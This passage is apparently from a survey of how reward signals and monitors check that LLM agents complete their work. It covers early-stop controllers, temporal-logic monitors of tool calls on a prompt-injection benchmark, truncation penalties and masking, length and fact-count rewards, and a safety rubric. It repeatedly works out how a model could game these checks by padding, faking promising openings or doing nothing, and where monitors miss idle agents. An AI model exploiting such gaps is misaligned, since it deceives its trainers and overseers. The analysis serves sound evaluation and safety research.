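Gill and colleagues stopped a run as soon as this number rose above 0.9 or fell below 0.1. On τ²-bench, this rule ended 45 percent of runs early, and the prediction was right for 84 percent of them. On a benchmark of function calls, it ended 37 percent early and the prediction was right for 90 percent of those. On AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical cases, predictions were close to chance at every threshold. The agents solved each task in some runs and failed it in others, so the accuracy doesn't come from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

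These are forecasts in the sense used for mathematics, because every run in the training data continued to its natural end. Gill and colleagues also used them in reinforcement learning, where a controller stopped a run once the prediction was confident and used the predicted outcome as the reward. Runs it didn't stop were rewarded according to their actual result. After training, the baseline model passed 35.0 percent of test tasks. The most cautious version of the controller saved 10.1 percent of the computation, and the model trained with it passed 35.6 percent. The most aggressive version saved 63.0 percent, and its model passed 28.3 percent. With three training runs per version and standard deviations of 2 to 6 points, only the larger drops in pass rate are meaningful.

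This arrangement gives the agent little reason to stop by itself. If it quits before the controller steps in, its reward is the true result, as the formal argument supports. But a promising opening can earn the full reward if the controller stops the run there. The agent could in principle learn to produce openings that look successful, as the mathematics models did. Gill and colleagues saw no such collapse in 50 batches of training, which is a fairly short test.

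### Formal monitors of tool calls

A developer can also write the rules for an agent in temporal logic and have a monitor check them. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did this with recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails and files that an agent reads. One of their rules is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)).

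The square means "always" and the filled diamond means "at some earlier point", so whenever the agent does something destructive, such as deleting a record, an approval must already have happened. The other four rules have the same form and cover payments, sending data outside, switching off protections, and changing settings or operating devices.

The monitor first reduces a run to the events that matter. In one run from a second benchmark, an agent searched a database, read a record, asked for confirmation to delete it and then deleted it. Only the approval and the deletion remain, in that order, so the monitor raises no alarm. In another run, data left the system with no recorded approval, so the monitor raises an alarm.

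On AgentDojo, the five rules flagged 70.1 percent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 percent of harmless runs. The main problem was AgentDojo's format rather than the rules' logic. The user sends only one message, at the start, so an approval can never appear later and the rules flag every risky action. A narrower rule, which flagged bank transfers only if the recipient hadn't appeared in earlier account data, reduced false alarms on the banking tasks from 44.0 to 24.0 percent, but also reduced detection from 79.2 to 70.0 percent.

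Rules of this form can catch some skipped steps. τ-bench's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, and Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approval before the change in 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs. A monitor could check for missing confirmations, which τ-bench's own grader ignores. But it would raise the alarm only when the agent makes a change, so it would miss runs where the agent never makes one.

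None of the five rules requires an action to happen. An agent that returns at once on the refund task makes no tool calls and violates none of them. Kekatos and colleagues left the 96 AgentDojo runs without tool calls out of their main analysis, which is reasonable in a study of attacks but means that the results say nothing about idle agents. A rule for required work would have to look forward:

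□ ∀r (refund_request(r) → ◇ answered(r)).

The open diamond means "now or at some later point". This makes the requirement open-ended, so the monitor can report a violation only if it has a deadline or a signal that the run is over.

The software around an agent can supply that signal, because it handles the agent's attempt to return. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, used this in experiments where one agent had to work through a long series of tasks, 1,284 in one case. A guard enforced the requirement to attempt every task by refusing any earlier return and making the agent continue. The guard checks only that the agent has attempted each task, so it also accepts careless attempts.

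## Completeness checks and what they cost

The simplest completeness check is whether the output finished with an end marker or was cut off at the length limit. The program that runs the model already has this information, and the check requires no knowledge of the task.

### Penalising a missing end marker

Developers have used this check since at least 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues trained language models on human preferences. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes the check as part of reproducing a later OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. The model always writes the same number of tokens. The program discards everything after the first end marker and passes the rest to a reward model. If there is no end marker, the summary gets a fixed score of −1 instead.

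The reward model learned to score text only at the end marker, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless. Lambert warns that regular truncation produces unpredictable scores. The fixed score avoids this problem and, because it is a penalty, also trains the summarizing model to finish within the limit.

A penalty for unfinished outputs can only discourage them if it is lower than the score a finished answer would get. In one example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a model that hasn't yet had reinforcement learning writes a complete one-sentence summary, and a reward model scores it at −3.4. Running on to the length limit would have scored −1, which is 2.4 points higher. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses a penalty of about −10, so a finished answer is much less likely to score below it.

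Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score instead of replacing it, which keeps the unreliable score in the reward. For example, if the reward model gives a truncated text 5 points, a penalty of 1 leaves it with 4.

The penalty catches only truncation. A response of "Thank you." followed by an end marker passes, and stopping early is the easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty.

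### Leaving cut-off answers out of training

Reasoning models write much longer answers, and many of the truncated ones would have been correct with a higher length limit. *DAPO* (2025) argues that penalising truncated answers gives the model a misleading training signal, because sound reasoning gets a bad score only because it is long. It proposes masking these answers instead, which means leaving them out of the model's update.

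With the penalty, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30 percent on the AIME 2024 competition. With masking it scored 36. A later step added a softer penalty that grows with length. For an answer of n tokens, the amount added to the reward is

- 0, if n is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − n) / 4,096, if n is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if n is above 20,480.

A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This step raised the score from 38 to 41, but the developers added their changes one after another, so the gains might differ if the changes were made in a different order.

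*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking and penalties more directly. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in four stages, with limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens, and ran each stage both ways. Masking helped clearly in the first stage, where about 30 percent of answers initially exceeded the limit. It helped less in the second and made almost no difference in the third. In the last stage the penalty did better:

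| Test | Masking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The AIME differences are close to noise. By the paper's estimate, each AIME 2024 score has a standard deviation of 0.7, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.0. Still, the pattern over the four stages makes sense. Truncated answers are often good but unfinished when the length limit is tight, and a more generous limit leaves a larger share that were making no progress.

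With masking, answers may keep growing. *UloRL* (2025) reports that length increased rapidly, and it went back to scoring truncated answers as wrong, which worked about as well as the softer penalty. In *VL Norm* (2025), masking led to the longest answers and the softer penalty to the shortest, and neither helped. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that masking had only a small effect on length.

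*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports the extreme case. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 coding problems, alongside a second network, the critic, that predicts the reward. Training makes an answer more likely when its reward exceeds the critic's prediction. When the researchers removed truncated answers from the training of both networks, the share of truncated answers rose towards 100 percent, while the reward among finished answers also rose.

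They explain this with a short derivation. Let R be the reward, s the problem and C the event that the answer finishes. If the critic is accurate, removing truncated answers from both networks changes the goal of training from E[R | s] to

E[R | s, C],

the average reward among finished answers only. Suppose one way of working always finishes and earns 0.5 on average, while another finishes one time in ten and then earns 0.9. If truncated answers earn nothing, the second way is worth 0.09 overall. Training would still favour it, because 0.9 is more than 0.5.

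The remedy is to mask truncated answers when training the model but keep them when training the critic. Suppose half the answers are truncated and score 0, while the finished ones average 0.6. A critic trained only on finished answers predicts 0.6, so finished answers are no better than expected and training doesn't encourage finishing. If the critic is trained on all the answers, it predicts 0.3. Finished answers then beat the prediction by 0.3 on average, so training makes finishing more likely. This version was the most stable of the three that Zhou and colleagues compared, although truncation still spiked near step 160. Without masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly.

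This may also explain why masking worked well in *DAPO*. Its method has no critic and compares each answer with the average for the same problem. If masked truncated answers still count towards that average, finished answers look good by comparison.

Guidance on masking differs between training libraries. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a masking option for reproducing the DAPO results, while Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* recommends leaving it off because it interferes with the term that keeps a model close to its starting point.

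### Finished runs with nothing in them

An empty answer that ends normally needs a separate test. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, the reference page for another training library, lists a setting, off by default, that reduces the reward to zero if the final answer is empty. Zero is a penalty only if other answers earn more. Where a wrong answer earns −1, as in DAPO, an empty answer would score higher than a wrong one.

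*ARCHER* (Dixit, Patel and colleagues, 2026) rewards small mathematics models partly for giving a final answer and, separately, for not stopping too early. The same part of the reward also favours brevity, which works against completeness. The method beat the best comparable one by 5.5 points on average, but it also includes a calculator and new training data, so the gain is weak evidence that the completeness signals help.

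Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, combine several checks in a reward for training agents to use tools safely:

- A run that doesn't finish gets −0.5.
- A finished run gets a rubric score between −1 and 1.
- A finished run with no written reasoning before its final response loses another 0.6, because a model might otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut.

The rubric has four parts: safe use of tools, safe inputs to those tools, a safe response, and helpfulness. Each part contains weighted yes-or-no criteria. If a run meets a share p of the criteria by weight, it scores 2p − 1 on that part. The rubric score is a weighted average of the part scores, and the weights depend on the type of task.

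| Part of the rubric | Harmful task | Sensitive task | Benign task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Inputs | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Now take an agent that calls no tools and replies "Thank you." Assume that the three safety parts contain only prohibitions, which it can't violate, and that it meets none of the helpfulness criteria. On a benign task, the rubric score is

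(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 3.0) / 4.5 = −0.33.

The other scores follow in the same way:

| Task | "Thank you." | "Thank you.", no reasoning | Half the helpfulness criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Sensitive | 0.41 | −0.19 | 0.71 |
| Benign | −0.33 | −0.93 | 0.33 |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because doing nothing is close to the right response to a harmful request. A rubric can also require an explicit refusal. If that requirement is non-negotiable and failing it lowers the response part to −1, "Thank you." scores only 0.17. The sensitive tasks are the real problem, because they are legitimate requests that need at least one tool call, yet an agent that does nothing can score 0.41. Including the required call in the tool criteria would lower that score.

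The minimum length in the sample rubric is 1, so almost any reply is long enough. The reasoning penalty applies only to an empty trace, so a single word avoids it. An agent may score higher by not finishing, because a finished run that meets less than a quarter of the criteria by weight scores below −0.5.

None of this caused a collapse in the reported training runs. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on a function-calling test fell from 83.7 percent before training to 79.5 percent after. One comparison reward gave a finished run 1 if a safety model approved it and −1 otherwise, and gave an unfinished run −0.5. It didn't require the model to do any work, and one of the three models trained with it fell to 0 percent on the same test. But that model also collapsed under a reward that did require a tool call on both sensitive and benign tasks, so the missing requirement can't be the whole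 explanation.

### Length as a stand-in for content

When the expected length is roughly known, a check can also test whether an output is long enough. The best-known example comes from machine translation. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, measures what share of a translation's words and short phrases also appear in human reference translations. Very short outputs can score well on this measure, called precision. In one example from the paper, the output is only "of the", which has perfect precision because both words and the phrase appear in a reference translation.

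BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference, the penalty is

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

The shortest reference in the example has 16 words. A two-word output would get a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 16/2), or about 0.0009, and an eight-word output would get 0.37. The ratio is undefined for an empty output, which software normally scores as 0.

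BLEU computes its brevity penalty from total lengths over the whole test set. If one of 100 translations is empty, a few extra words in each of the others can make up for the missing length. The penalty also depends only on length, so a translation that drops a clause but is wordy elsewhere avoids the penalty, although the extra words may lower precision.

Models readily adjust their output length to the reward during training. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained mathematics models without checking any answers. A correctly formatted solution received 1 point plus a length reward, which rose from 0 for no text to 1 at half the token limit, then fell to −1 at the limit. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, a solution of 1,536 tokens receives the full 2 points even if it is wrong, while a bare final answer of ten tokens receives about 1.01.

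One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.8 percent on three tests after this training, compared with 53.0 percent after training on correct answers. Much of that gap comes from two problems on the 30-question AIME. Answers quickly grew until the program cut them off when the researchers moved the peak to the limit, and kept shrinking when they moved it to a tenth of the limit.

A reward for length alone also encourages padding. Chen and colleagues rewarded each answer for correctness and added a reward for the share of the available length it used. Answers got longer, fewer of them finished, and accuracy fell.

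### Counting facts instead of words

For answers to open questions, a program can count facts. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into short factual statements and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. This share measures precision, as BLEU's first factor does, and excludes cases where the model declines to answer. If a text has fewer than ten facts, the released software also applies a version of BLEU's penalty, e^(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of facts.

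Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, built a recall term into the measure itself. Their checker, SAFE, looks up each fact with a search engine. If S facts are supported and N are not, then

precision = S / (S + N), recall = min(S / K, 1),

and F1@K is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0. K is the number of facts a reader is assumed to want. The researchers used 64, the median for a set of model answers, and 178, the maximum.

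A model asked "Tell me about Marie Curie" might answer "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw in 1867." This answer contains three facts, all true.

| Answer | Supported | Not supported | FActScore, no penalty | FActScore, with penalty | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Long, some errors | 50 | 14 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Long, never mentions radioactivity | 64 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
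| Empty | 0 | 0 | left out | left out | 0 |

Precision alone ranks the single sentence above the long answer with errors, and recall reverses the order. But this recall measure counts any supported fact, whether or not a reader needs it, so the biography that omits radioactivity gets a perfect recall score. A model trained on F1@64 could raise its score by adding true but unimportant details.

K also has to suit the question. If someone asks only for Curie's profession and place and date of birth, the one-sentence answer is complete but still scores 0.09. With K at 178, even the long answer with errors drops from 0.78 to 0.41. Checking each fact also costs money, about 19 cents per answer according to Wei and colleagues.

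### Lists written from the task

To notice that radioactivity is missing, a judge needs a list of what the answer should contain. Someone has to write the list from the task before reading the output, since a list drawn from the output can't include what the output left out.

Such lists helped judges find omissions in clinical notes and code, but the pipeline for clinical notes still missed three quarters of the omissions, and the code judges had already named the missing piece in their own notes.

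Models now write many of these lists. In RUBAS, GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each task, and a program discards any rubric that refers to tool inputs that don't exist. This removes impossible requirements but can't detect missing ones. Loye and colleagues compared rubrics from three models with human-revised versions on 200 tasks. The revised rubrics were generally stricter, mainly because the models' criteria were too permissive or too vague. GPT-5.1's rubrics came closest, with an average difference of 0.115 in the resulting scores. Five sets of its rubrics differed from each other by about as much (0.120). Agreement between models is weak evidence of completeness, because they can all omit the same requirement.

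Incomplete lists are common, as the audit of Claude's specifications for software issues showed. Their effect on the catch rate is easy to estimate. If a list contains 80 percent of the requirements and the judge notices 90 percent of listed items that are missing, it catches

0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent

of single omissions, provided that outputs are as likely to lack one requirement as another. In training that condition may not last. Leaving out an unlisted item costs the model nothing, so it can save effort there, and the omissions that remain are increasingly the ones the list can't catch.

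Longer lists have the opposite problem. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a present item as absent 1 percent of the time, independently for each item, and rejects an output if it reports any item absent. With 5 items it rejects 5 percent of complete outputs, with 20 items 18 percent, and with 60 items 45 percent. Averaging the items avoids this but reduces the penalty for each omission. In RUBAS, missing one of ten equally weighted criteria lowers that part of the score from 1 to 0.8. RUBAS compromises by making a few criteria non-negotiable, so that missing any one of them can fail the whole part.

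A model can also satisfy a list without doing the work. If an item only requires certain words, any reply containing them passes. The RUBAS template can instead require that a tool was called and returned a success message, which is harder to fake. It also caps reply length and the number of tool calls, so an agent can't try everything.

Checking completeness can take little computation. RUBAS uses each rubric for eight runs in each of three passes through the data, so its 2,353 rubrics covered about 56,000 runs. Programs check every criterion except refusal, which needs a model. Criteria for an essay or a medical answer are rarely that easy to program, so a model usually has to check each item in each output.

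### Which check catches what

The table also includes five checks from earlier tests. "In part" means that the result depends on the condition given.

| Check | Empty answer | Truncation | Omission | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a missing end marker | no | yes | no | penalises sound but long reasoning |
| Masking truncated answers | no | no, only removes them from training | no | answers may grow |
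| Minimum length or brevity penalty | yes | in part, if much is missing | no, if the rest is long enough | padding |
| FActScore without a length penalty | no | no | no | rewards short, safe answers |
| F1@K | yes | in part, if fewer than K facts remain | no, if K other facts are present | padding with true details, one search or more per fact |
| Checklist written from the task | yes, if it contains a requirement | in part, if the lost content is listed | in part, if the item is listed | writing the list, false alarms |
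| Verifiable reward | yes | yes, unless the answer came before the cut | no, if the final answer is right | needs a known answer |
| Judge trained on truncated answers marked wrong | yes, almost always | in part, tested only on openings | no, if the final answer is right | extra training data |
| List of facts from a source document | yes | in part, if listed facts are lost | in part, about a quarter to a third of notes | several model calls, or a carefully set threshold |
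| Rule against empty patches | yes | no | no | almost none |
| Generated tests for code | yes, if they test new behaviour | in part, if they test the missing behaviour | in part, for the same reason | wrong tests reject good patches |
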